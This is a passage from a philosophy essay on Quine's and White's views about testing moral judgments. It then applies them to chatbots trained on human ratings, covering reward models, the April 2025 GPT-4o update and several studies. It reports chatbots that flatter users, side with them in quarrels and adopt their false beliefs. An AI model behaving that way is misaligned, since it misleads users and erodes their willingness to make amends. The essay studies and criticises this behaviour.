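Suppose the mother accepted the first three lines but feels she has done nothing wrong. If she therefore denies line 5, she must also change something else. She may reject the principle in line 1, perhaps by adding exceptions to it. She may deny line 3 and decide that a fetus is not yet a human being. As with the litmus paper, she could in principle give up a law of logic. Or she may keep all the lines and distrust her feeling. Pihlström (2011), in *Morton White's Philosophy of Culture*, notes that White treated reports of feelings as fallible, so people can give them up when they conflict with other beliefs. For White, the feeling obliges her to choose among these options, whichever choice is right. Another woman who accepted the same premises might feel guilty and have nothing to revise.

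If she denies line 3, she changes her description of what happened because of a moral judgment. White compared this apparent cheating to changing one's logic because of a physics experiment, which Quine had allowed.

If White is right, Nora can test her father's rule against her own feelings. She expects to feel ashamed when she tells the teacher about the bully, but she feels relieved, even though nobody has approved of what she did. Her relief gives her a reason to reconsider the rule, just as the green paper gives the scientist a reason to check the bottle.

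But Nora's feelings depend a good deal on her upbringing, while the colour of the paper doesn't depend on the scientist's. If conscience is a set of acquired reactions, as Grabarczyk thought, with more thorough training she would have felt the shame she expected. Many of the slaveholders presumably felt no shame. A feeling that surprises someone is independent of the rule she is applying, but it may still come from approval she received earlier. White accepted a degree of cultural relativism in his account. Pihlström adds that feelings of obligation can conflict. Someone in a terrible situation may feel bound both to kill and not to kill, and reorganising her beliefs may not remove the conflict.

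### Why Quine rejected 'That's outrageous'

According to Sinclair, Quine replied in 1986 that White's proposal was plausible on its own terms, and asked what evidence it would require. Scientists test a belief by deriving from it a conditional that joins two observation sentences, which are sentences that witnesses agree on outright. One describes a set-up and the other a result, as in 'If the paper goes into this jar, it turns red'. To test moral beliefs this way, people would need moral observation sentences.

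Quine denied that 'That's outrageous' is an observation sentence. He was willing to suppose that everyone would assent to it on seeing certain evil acts, such as someone beating a disabled person or stealing a wreath, without needing to know anything more. But people also say it of many other acts, and their verdicts on those depend on information that other witnesses lack. Suppose Nora sees a man put a crying child into a car and drive away. She thinks nothing of it if she knows that he is the child's father and that they are late for the dentist, but she is outraged if she knows that a court has forbidden him to see the child. A bystander who knows neither fact can't tell which reaction is right. People seldom need this kind of information to judge 'That's a rabbit'.

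Quine also distinguished sensation from emotion. He thought publicly observable events reliably produce the same sensations in different people, but people share a moral reaction only if they also share further information. *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics* (Oyedola and Oyedola, 2012) reports his objection that anyone who treats emotions like sensations is either making a false analogy or inventing a sixth, moral sense. Quine had long wanted evidence to be public, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his demand in 1974 that people seek it in external objects, where observers can examine it together. Alican also objects to White that one person can't inspect another's feelings, even if both feel the same.

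White replied that Quine had admitted that sentences can be more or less observational. If so, assent from most speakers should be enough, and most would call the beating outrageous. Quine already allowed that a small group of scientists may agree on sight about things other people can't judge. Even 'That's green' can depend on special knowledge, as when physicists say it because an instrument has detected a certain wavelength. People may also withdraw 'This looks red' because of their other beliefs, so feelings aren't the only evidence that can be mistaken. White granted that sentences about feelings often depend on other beliefs, while Quine's observation sentences usually don't, but he thought the difference was only one of degree.

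Relying on what most speakers would say creates a new problem. The Quakers who disowned Lay presumably would not have called a slave sale outrageous, so if they are the relevant community, their lack of outrage counts as evidence against him. Pihlström also worries that if moral feelings rest on what most speakers are disposed to say, the result is relativism, and White can't explain how an obligation could bind people regardless of what they feel.

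Agreement on sight doesn't guarantee a correct judgment outside ethics either. In his *Replies* (1968), Quine imagines a superstitious community where people are conditioned to use 'demonic possession' as an observation term, with epileptic fits as the standard cases. A child could learn this as she learns 'red', and everyone might agree about each new case. Later she could learn a theory about demons and discover that it is false. Her neighbours' agreement helped them teach her the term but gave her no evidence that demons exist.

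### Could a child learn 'That's bad' on sight?

Other philosophers have looked for a more promising moral sentence. Owen Flanagan argued in 1988 that Quine's best case was a poor one, because beating and wreath stealing look quite different and people apply a general word like 'outrageous' less consistently than a narrower word like 'cruel'. (People also can't identify stealing just by looking, since a man lifting a wreath from a grave may be the gardener.) Flanagan proposed a sentence calling it cruel of a particular man to torture a disabled person, and thought it nearly as observational as 'That's a rabbit'. Jay Campbell objected in 1996 that this sentence combines 'That man is torturing him' with 'That's cruel', and that people's verdicts on 'That's cruel' still vary with what they know.

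Sinclair answers that Campbell's standard would exclude every observation sentence. In his later work, Quine accepted that adults can withdraw any of them because of other beliefs, as someone withdraws 'It's raining' on noticing a garden sprinkler. Quine needs sentences that Sinclair, drawing on the philosopher Peter Hylton, calls highly observational. Adults seldom misuse these sentences, and a child can learn much of their use from the appropriate stimulation alone. Sinclair thinks that 'That's outrageous' fails this test, and that 'That's cruel' does better but perhaps not well enough. He thinks 'That's bad' passes and puts it on a par with 'It's raining', because a child can partly master it with the help of her parents' reactions and learn the rest later.

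This comparison is hard to accept because sprinklers rarely cause much confusion about rain. But a child who judges badness by what she sees will misjudge a nurse with a needle, two friends wrestling, and a woman dragging a toddler out of the road by one arm. She will also miss any lie told in a pleasant voice.

Her parents' reactions, like the reprimands for hitting and biting, also fit several meanings of 'bad' equally well. Sinclair supports his view with Quine's remark that careful instruction makes people's moral values highly uniform. But if instruction produces the agreement, people can't use that agreement to check the instruction. Adults also teach children to say 'It's raining', but they teach only the words. People then agree that it is raining because they can all see the rain.

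Sinclair accepts only part of White's view. White described moral principles as a bridge from what people sense to what they feel obliged to do, so the mother's feeling depends on her beliefs about fetuses and killing. By White's own account, then, nobody could learn to report such feelings mainly from stimulation, and the reports can't be highly observational. Sinclair therefore gives feelings a smaller role, in which they can support a moral judgment by fitting with observations and a person's other beliefs.

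He also thinks that both White and Quine overstated the importance of observation. Quine admitted that economists and historians often lack observational checkpoints and still help people understand things. And when two people disagree because one knows more, that person can often share what she knows. The bystander who saw the crying child could ask Nora about the man in the car. But this won't help people who disagree despite knowing the same facts.

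### Did Quine contradict himself?

In 1982 Flanagan had argued more broadly that Quine's view of ethics conflicted with his naturalism and holism. Machado sets out Gibson's summary of the argument in several premises. A shorter version follows.

1. According to Quine, sentences face experience only as a group.
2. So no single sentence in a theory corresponds to the world.
3. Coherence is therefore the only standard of truth, in science as much as in ethics.
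4. So Quine can't call ethics weaker than science because it has only coherence.

Gibson replied in 1988 that the second step exaggerates Quine's holism. Quine had warned against exaggerating it, and said that observation sentences have empirical content individually, while other sentences have it in varying degrees. The scientist with the litmus paper may choose among several explanations of the green colour, but she didn't choose how the paper looked.

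Oyedola and Oyedola think Gibson is right about this. They point out that Flanagan first called consistency, a reluctance to change one's beliefs and the needs of practice ultimately the only constraints on a system of sentences. He later left out "only" and added feedback from observation to the list. They think this changed the issue instead of answering Gibson.

Flanagan also argued that practice is the equivalent of observation in ethics. People find out whether a way of life is good by trying it, and they value truthfulness partly because it helps them achieve their aims. So he thought Quine was wrong to look for the empirical foothold of a moral code in the act itself rather than in its consequences.

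If Nora reports the bully and he stops, she learns that reporting works. If the class then avoids her, she has to decide whether the smaller children's safety was worth it, and she can't settle that by observing the consequences. Alican similarly objects that people need moral values to sort out consequences, and they can't observe those values. Olowoniyi, in *W.V.O. Quine on Ethics and Correspondence Theory of Truth*, adds that practice usually follows from a moral rule. People respect their elders because they think they ought to, so the practice can't justify the rule.

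Gibson thought that Flanagan's 'practice' was just Quine's causal reduction under another name, and so could test means but not ultimate ends. To give ultimate ends the same standing as scientific predictions, Flanagan would have to explain what makes people's aims correct, beyond the fact that they have them. Gibson found no such explanation in Flanagan's work.

Oyedola and Oyedola reply that refuting Flanagan doesn't prove Quine right, since Gibson admitted only that he didn't know what such an explanation might look like. The philosopher Gbenga Fasiku suggested that moral statements correspond to facts in possible worlds, which are ways we can imagine the world might have been. Olowoniyi objects that something we merely imagine isn't a fact in Quine's sense. An imagined world also can't correct Nora as the pond did, because she can imagine that sticks sink.

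Machado defends Quine by arguing that water freezes at 0°C whatever theory an observer holds, but what someone observes as a moral act depends on her own morality. Someone who thinks slavery was wrong even before anyone thought so could reply that this assumes what Machado has to prove. Machado also argues that Quine would hardly have offered utilitarianism as a partial remedy for the infirmity if there were none. This shows that Quine meant the claim seriously, but Quine could still have been inconsistent.

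Some critics reject the comparison with science. Oyedola and Oyedola cite Michele Moody-Adams, who argued in 1990 that science seeks agreement about what is true, while moral reflection leads people to examine their own beliefs and attitudes. Olowoniyi calls Quine's comparison a pseudo-problem that would disappear if philosophers studied each field separately. But children learn 'acid' and 'wrong' from the same people. If those people taught Nora badly, she can use litmus paper to correct her mistakes about acid, but she still needs a way to correct her mistakes about wrongness. Examining her own beliefs and attitudes may help, but she will judge them by the standards she was taught.

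### Can a moral judgment be false?

If moral judgments only express attitudes, as noncognitivists believe, nothing could show them to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether Quine held this view. In *Quine on Ethics*, Folke Tersman (1998) finds a fairly conventional noncognitivism in Quine's writings. Tersman cites Quine's 1986 statement that moral judgments differ from cognitive ones in their relation to observation, which seems to imply that moral judgments aren't cognitive. But Quine also said that ethics has a coherence theory of truth, and it would hardly need one if moral judgments couldn't be true.

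In *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, Feleppa (2001) says that Quine appears committed to both noncognitivism and its opposite, cognitivism. Feleppa suggests that Donald Davidson's theory of how people interpret one another could reduce the tension, because its account of evaluative language seems to combine elements of both views. Machado thinks Quine was a cognitivist about means and an emotivist about ultimate ends. Alican says Quine was probably neither a cognitivist nor a noncognitivist, because he was more interested in whether observers agree than in whether what they say is true. Machado's reading fits Quine's advice on resolving conflicts well, but Quine's remark about coherence covers ethics as a whole, including ultimate ends.

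This dispute makes only a limited difference to a learner. Even if Nora's judgments about ultimate ends can be false, she can't find out that they are if nobody can test them. If these judgments only express attitudes, other people may still be able to correct her for inconsistency, as Gibbard's account of the argument about lying allows.

### Correcting a child without more approval

A narrower version of Quine's argument holds. Neither White nor Flanagan found anything that tests ultimate ends the way litmus tests for acid. Feelings depend too much on training to serve as this test, and consequences matter only to someone who already values them. But Quine's remark that we can judge acts only by our moral standards makes moral judgments sound harder to correct than they are. People have many standards and many beliefs about the facts, and these can conflict whether or not anyone approves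 or disapproves.

Suppose a slaveholder had told Lay that planters in Barbados treated enslaved people well. Lay could have answered that he had seen planters starve and beat them. If the slaveholder had accepted this and still denied that owning slaves was a sin, Lay could have reminded him of the rule to treat others as he would want to be treated. The slaveholder would then have had to give up the rule, explain why it didn't apply, or admit that he was wrong. Lay's argument wouldn't have depended on how many Quakers approved of slavery. But if the slaveholder had been willing to give up the rule, no experiment could have shown him that he was wrong.

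Nora's father can likewise teach her moral words by approval, and she may still end up correcting him. He has taught her to help people who are hurt and not to tell tales. When the bully hits a small boy and only a teacher can stop it, she can't follow both rules. She can see that the boy is crying, whatever her father thinks about telling tales. She may decide that the rule against telling tales needs an exception he has never approved. If he had taught her only bad rules that never conflicted, she would have no reason to question them except whatever sympathy she was born with.

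## What follows for machines that learn values from human ratings?

Nora could correct her father because she had more to go on than his approval. Companies that build chatbots also use approval, by asking people which of two answers is better and adjusting the program to produce more answers like the ones they choose. If approval alone can't teach a child the whole use of 'good', it may not be enough for a machine either. But by the time anyone rates a chatbot's answers, the program has already processed a huge amount of writing in which people use the word.

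### 'Good' before any ratings

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that predicts the next word in a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Developers first train the model on a vast collection of writing, without using human ratings. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training software then slightly changes the numbers inside the model so that the word that actually comes next would have been more probable.

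Suppose a passage begins 'The knife was so blunt that it was no'. The next word may well be 'good', and a model that has learned the connection between knives and sharpness will predict it better than one that hasn't. After 'The syrup tasted horrible, but it was good for her', the word 'cough' is more likely than 'piano'. The collection also contains restaurant reviews, cricket reports, quarrels about ethics and sentences that begin 'If the film is good'. From such text, a model can learn to describe a good pear sensibly without ever having tasted one. It can learn much of what Nora couldn't learn from pleasure, somewhat as Kelli, the blind girl, learned about 'look' from her mother's sentences.

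Learning to predict text doesn't give a model any one standard of goodness, though. Some eighteenth-century writers defended slavery, and Benjamin Lay called it a sin. A model that predicts well will match the view of whichever text it is continuing. It may also follow a question with three more questions, if that is how such pages usually continue. Developers have to train it further to make it a useful assistant.

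### From comparisons to scores

Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that programs could be trained using people's comparisons. People watched pairs of short clips of programs playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or roughly $36 of work at the American minimum wage. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and their raters judged the new model's answers more appropriate than GPT-3's.

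OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more recent account of the order of training. The company takes a model that has learned from text and trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models. The model then writes its own answers, and the company scores them with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written standard (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

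Some training signals don't depend on anyone's opinion. When a proof checker or a test of computer code can score an answer, the score can track correctness directly, whereas a reward model fitted to people's preferences tracks those preferences, whatever they are. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) draw this contrast in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on ratings.

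A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B depends on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

*B-Pref* (2021) identifies the 2017 version of this formula as the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had used since the 1950s. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is one half. If A is 2 points ahead, it is about 88 per cent. Developers fit the scores so that the predicted chances match people's choices as closely as possible.

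Only the difference between the scores matters in this formula, so adding 100 points to both changes nothing. Raters also have to pick an answer even when both are bad. The comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another without showing that either is good.

Finally, the developers tune the language model to produce answers that score well. They usually subtract a penalty from the score when the answers become too unlike the original model's, which protects what the model learned from text. The weight of this penalty strongly affects the result.

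### Is a rating like a pear?

On the reconstruction of Quine's theory, when Nora says 'good' while eating a pear, her pleasure is both her cue and her reward. Nothing in a chatbot's training corresponds to eating the pear. The rating comes from outside, as the father's clapping did, and the model groups answers by features of the text, such as length, politeness or what they claim. The reward is therefore separate from what makes answers similar to the model, so a model learning from ratings is more like a child learning 'red' than a child learning 'good'. This is an inference from how the two kinds of learning work, not an experimental result.

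If the inference is right, ratings should be able to greatly change what a model calls good. Nora's dislike of olives had to be outweighed by her parent's approval before she would call them good. A model has no such dislike. The closest equivalent is the penalty for departing from the original model, and developers choose the size of that penalty.

How ratings change the model depends on what raters respond to. The answers people prefer are often true, clear and polite, and may also agree with the reader. If these features usually occur together, a reward model can predict ratings well without separating them. It may then learn only what raters call good, much as Nora could take 'wrong' to mean 'what Dad dislikes' and still predict every reprimand she got.

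Training a chatbot on human ratings differs in several ways from how Quine's child learns. Adults reward Nora for saying a word, but raters score whole answers, most of which don't contain 'good' at all. Ratings could make a chatbot's advice worse while it went on using 'good' correctly of knives and vaccines. The chatbot also learns from sentences before it is rewarded, whereas Nora is rewarded first. In machine training, a reward is a number that determines how the software changes the model. Quine's child repeats an episode because she enjoyed it, but the training procedure works whether or not a model enjoys anything.

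Training on ratings can change which answers a model treats as alike, because it changes the same network that does the grouping. The model's groupings may therefore not be entirely its own. Quine likewise allowed that children's sense of similarity changes as they grow up.

### What happens to the other 40 per cent?

People who rate chatbots disagree, as Nora and Tom did about tomatoes. Suppose developers show 1,000 people a brisk answer (A) and a chatty answer (B) to the same question, and 600 prefer A. To predict a 60 per cent chance that a person prefers A, the reward model has to score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

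According to the formula in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's paper, ideal tuning would then multiply each answer's original probability by exp(score ÷ penalty weight) and scale the results to add up to one. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the outcome depends only on the penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | Odds of A to B after tuning | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
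| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model's answers reflect the split among the raters. With a weight of 0.1, the model gives a chatty answer less than 2 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of the raters prefer one. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, have it write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. If they keep the best of five, they end up with A about 97 per cent of the time, and would even if only 51 per cent of raters had preferred it.

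This may not matter much for brisk and chatty answers, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a case where it does. A chatbot helps American students apply to college, and its makers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poor families. Most users are well off and would rather read about something else, so training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less, and poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

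Some invented figures show why the ratings can't reveal the problem. Suppose reading about the grant leaves each of eight richer students 1 point worse off and each of two poorer students 50 points better off. Mentioning it produces a total gain of 92 points, but the students vote eight to two against, and the reward model scores the answer that omits it higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, mentioning the grant would produce a total loss of 4 points, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover which answer has the greater average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

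When there are many possible answers, reward models rank them by a voting rule called the Borda count, which orders answers by how often, on average, each would win against the others. Under this rule, raters who understood the system could sometimes get a result they liked better by misreporting their preferences.

Raters may also disagree because they apply different standards. Geach said that a thing is good only as a thing of some kind, and we can similarly ask what a "better answer" is better at. The AI company Anthropic published a set of comparisons in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan's team fitted reward models to these comparisons and tested them on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe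 one for 52.4 per cent of these requests. The figure was 3.7 per cent for the model fitted to the harmlessness choices and 25.1 per cent for the model fitted to both. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at telling which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

One proposed remedy is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range is wide where raters or standards conflict, and a cautious developer can judge answers by its low end. In one version, this reduced the figure for harmful answers from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy about helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

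A developer who records who gave each rating can also fit separate scores for different groups of raters or for each user. This suits matters of taste. A chatbot that plans meals could suggest bananas to Nora and tomatoes to Tom, whatever most raters prefer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. But separate scores for groups don't settle how much each group should count when everyone must share one answer. And if the score for Nora's chatbot measures only Nora's approval, it has even less to counter her mistakes than a score pooled from many raters.

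### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. A model's tendency to tell users what pleases them, even when it is inaccurate or bad advice, is called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

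Users' ratings played some part in this. People can give a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the update used these ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that adding this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of each user, nobody can tell from the episode how much damage the ratings did by themselves.

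Approval misled OpenAI again when the company decided whether to release the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. No test before release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

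The testers had an idea of what a good answer is that didn't depend on whether the user liked it, which thumbs ratings couldn't supply. The forum post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a stronger conclusion from Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, that including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

A larger set of conversations offers limited support for the same conclusion. *When AI Colludes* describes an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which looked for those that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion than to conversations in general. But few people rate conversations, and those who do probably feel strongly about them. The researchers also couldn't confirm that anyone had come to believe anything false.

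### Do people rate flattery more highly?

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of agreement from everything else that changes when a company updates a product. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by testing 11 leading models for sycophancy, and found that they affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time.

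They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side afterwards rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those whose chatbot didn't, and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a quarrel, read a single reply and wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one.

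Yet across the experiments people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. If developers had trained a model on those ratings, they would have trained it to make people less likely to apologise. The experiments only compared replies that approved of what the user had done with replies that disapproved, so they can't show whether people were drawn to flattery or just put off by criticism.

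Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth got no special instructions. All four answered between 53 and 54 per cent of ordinary test questions correctly. On a different set of questions, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The version told to prioritise accuracy finished with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 per cent.

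Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The accurate version averaged 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. People were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version above the ordinary one. Another 198 people wrote emails with a chatbot's advice, and the final quality of their emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

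A critic who praises a poem because its reader already likes it is treating 'good' as 'pleasant to you'. Naveed and Fain tested for this by asking both versions for feedback on arguments, poems and pieces of mathematics, with and without a remark from the user such as 'I really like this'. When the ordinary version's two sets of feedback differed, the one that followed the remark was more favourable 94.7 per cent of the time. For the accurate version the figure was 65.2 per cent, still well above half.

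People may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. Cheng and colleagues varied manner separately and found no significant difference between how good people thought warm, human-sounding replies were and how good they thought neutral ones were, while taking the user's side did make a difference. In training, though, manner and agreement may be hard to separate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports a test in which original and warmer versions of models answered each question both with and without a user's mistaken belief attached. The warmer models could be more likely to adopt the mistake.

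The bias in people's ratings can affect a chatbot only if it gets into a reward model. Shapira and colleagues looked for it in publicly available reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a false answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

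The researchers suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. A reply that backs the user can seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is mistaken. Or the rater may share the mistake. The researchers suspect the second reason is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up buttons, but they haven't tested this.

Companies often check the quality of ratings by measuring whether raters agree with one another. This catches a rater who clicks at random, but not a bias that all the raters share. The Quakers who disowned Lay, for example, would have passed easily because they agreed with one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about raters who work under the same conditions, which may affect their judgment in the same way.

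### Rules, reasons and roles

A company can write down what it wants and score answers against that. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model compares answers using a list of written principles, so people don't have to rate every pair. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of approach, because a rule doesn't inherit raters' biases. In a small example from Naveed and Fain's study, a written instruction made the accurate version stick to the right answer far more often than the ordinary version, without any new ratings.

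But a person or a model has to apply the rule. The Model Spec didn't stop the GPT-4o update because OpenAI hadn't tested for sycophancy. The company has since said that it will run such tests and that the results can block a release. If a model applies the rule, it has to judge which answers count as 'honest' or 'unfair', and it learns what those words mean from text and perhaps from earlier ratings. And since people liked the accurate version less, a company that judges its rules by users' approval would have a reason to drop this rule.

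Raters could also give reasons. A thumbs-down on a medical answer might mean that it was wrong, rude or too long, and one sentence from the rater would show which. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which a person comments on an answer, the model writes several revisions, and software picks the one that best takes the comment into account. The researchers then train the model on the chosen revisions. On a simple test, removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, while the three smaller ones managed less than 10 per cent. Much better models now exist. But the method still assumes that the comment is right, and a rater who likes an answer because it agrees with her may sincerely write that it is well argued.

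*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for training on what answers must not do. The question 'Which is better?' makes a rater reduce many considerations to one choice. Agreement with the user is easy to notice and correlates with quality, so it still influences that choice. The paper concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. This seems too strong, since the reward models that Shapira's team tested favoured correction on most questions. A list of forbidden answers could also be ambiguous, because, like Nora's reprimands, it could fit several meanings of 'wrong' equally well.

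A more direct remedy is to subtract points from any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that would stop tuning from making a model more sycophantic. To use it, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, including implied agreement, and they need to know that the belief is false. They can look up the capital of Australia, but if a user believes that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, they have only moral standards to go by and no independent test.

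The philosopher and computer scientist Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should be aligned with the standards appropriate to their job rather than with preferences. A general assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant. They think much existing training already works this way implicitly. When a company asks raters which answer is less harmful, the raters apply a standard of harmlessness rather than report what they would enjoy reading, so their choices are evidence about that standard.

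This is close to Geach's view of knives. If 'assistant' sets a standard as 'knife' does, then a rater who picks the flattering answer has made a mistake, and developers can correct her choice or discard it. Her choice can't be a mistake if the target is whatever she prefers. The proposal therefore gives developers a reason to treat some ratings as errors, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't provide.

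But 'assistant' sets a less definite standard than 'knife'. Most people would agree that a good assistant doesn't invent facts, but they would agree less about whether it should tell a grieving user that his plan is foolish, or help with a lawful but cruel letter. The role itself can also be bad, as a burglar's assistant's is, even though he may be very good at it. So the standards for a role need some justification beyond the role itself, and people will disagree about that as they do about morals generally.

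### Can text supply what ratings leave out?

A defender of ratings can reply that the model has already learned from text how people use 'honest', 'kind' and 'good', including when they say that something pleasant isn't good. The ratings only have to indicate which of these patterns the model's answers should follow, not teach 'good' from nothing. A few thousand comparisons might be enough, just as a child who can already tell colours apart needs only a few lessons to learn 'red'.

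Some evidence supports this. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that programs that learned to act in an environment with people in it also picked up information about what those people preferred, though nobody had tried to teach them this. A program that used this information could predict preferences from less data. These were not language models, so the support is indirect.

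The defender gets more support from the arithmetic of tuning. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake 55 per cent of the time, and the penalty weight is 0.1. If the original model agrees with the mistake in 20 per cent of its answers, ideal tuning raises this to 65 per cent, but if it agrees in only 1 per cent, tuning raises this to about 7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude more generally that a model confident of the truth, whatever the user thinks, is almost immune to this effect. Better learning from text could therefore protect a model from somewhat biased ratings.

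Naveed and Fain's results also suggest that the knowledge is in the model, since it gave many more right answers when told to put accuracy first. But the ordinary version still needed that instruction after its developer's further training, which counts against the claim that ratings are enough.

A model also learns from text what people like to hear. A model that says what is true and one that says what the user believes will give the same answer whenever the user is right, so ratings of those answers can't distinguish them. Only cases in which the user is wrong can distinguish them, but raters are most tempted to reward agreement in those cases, and training on more ratings of the same kind will reproduce that bias more precisely.

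If somebody had built a chatbot from everything in print in Philadelphia in 1738, it could have produced Lay's argument, because the collection would have included his book and the rule to treat others as you would wish to be treated. If the leading Quakers had then rated its answers, the slaveholders among them would have marked the argument down, and a low penalty weight would have made it rarer still. To keep the argument in, the builders would have had to give the rule more weight than the ratings, and the ratings would have given them no reason to do that.
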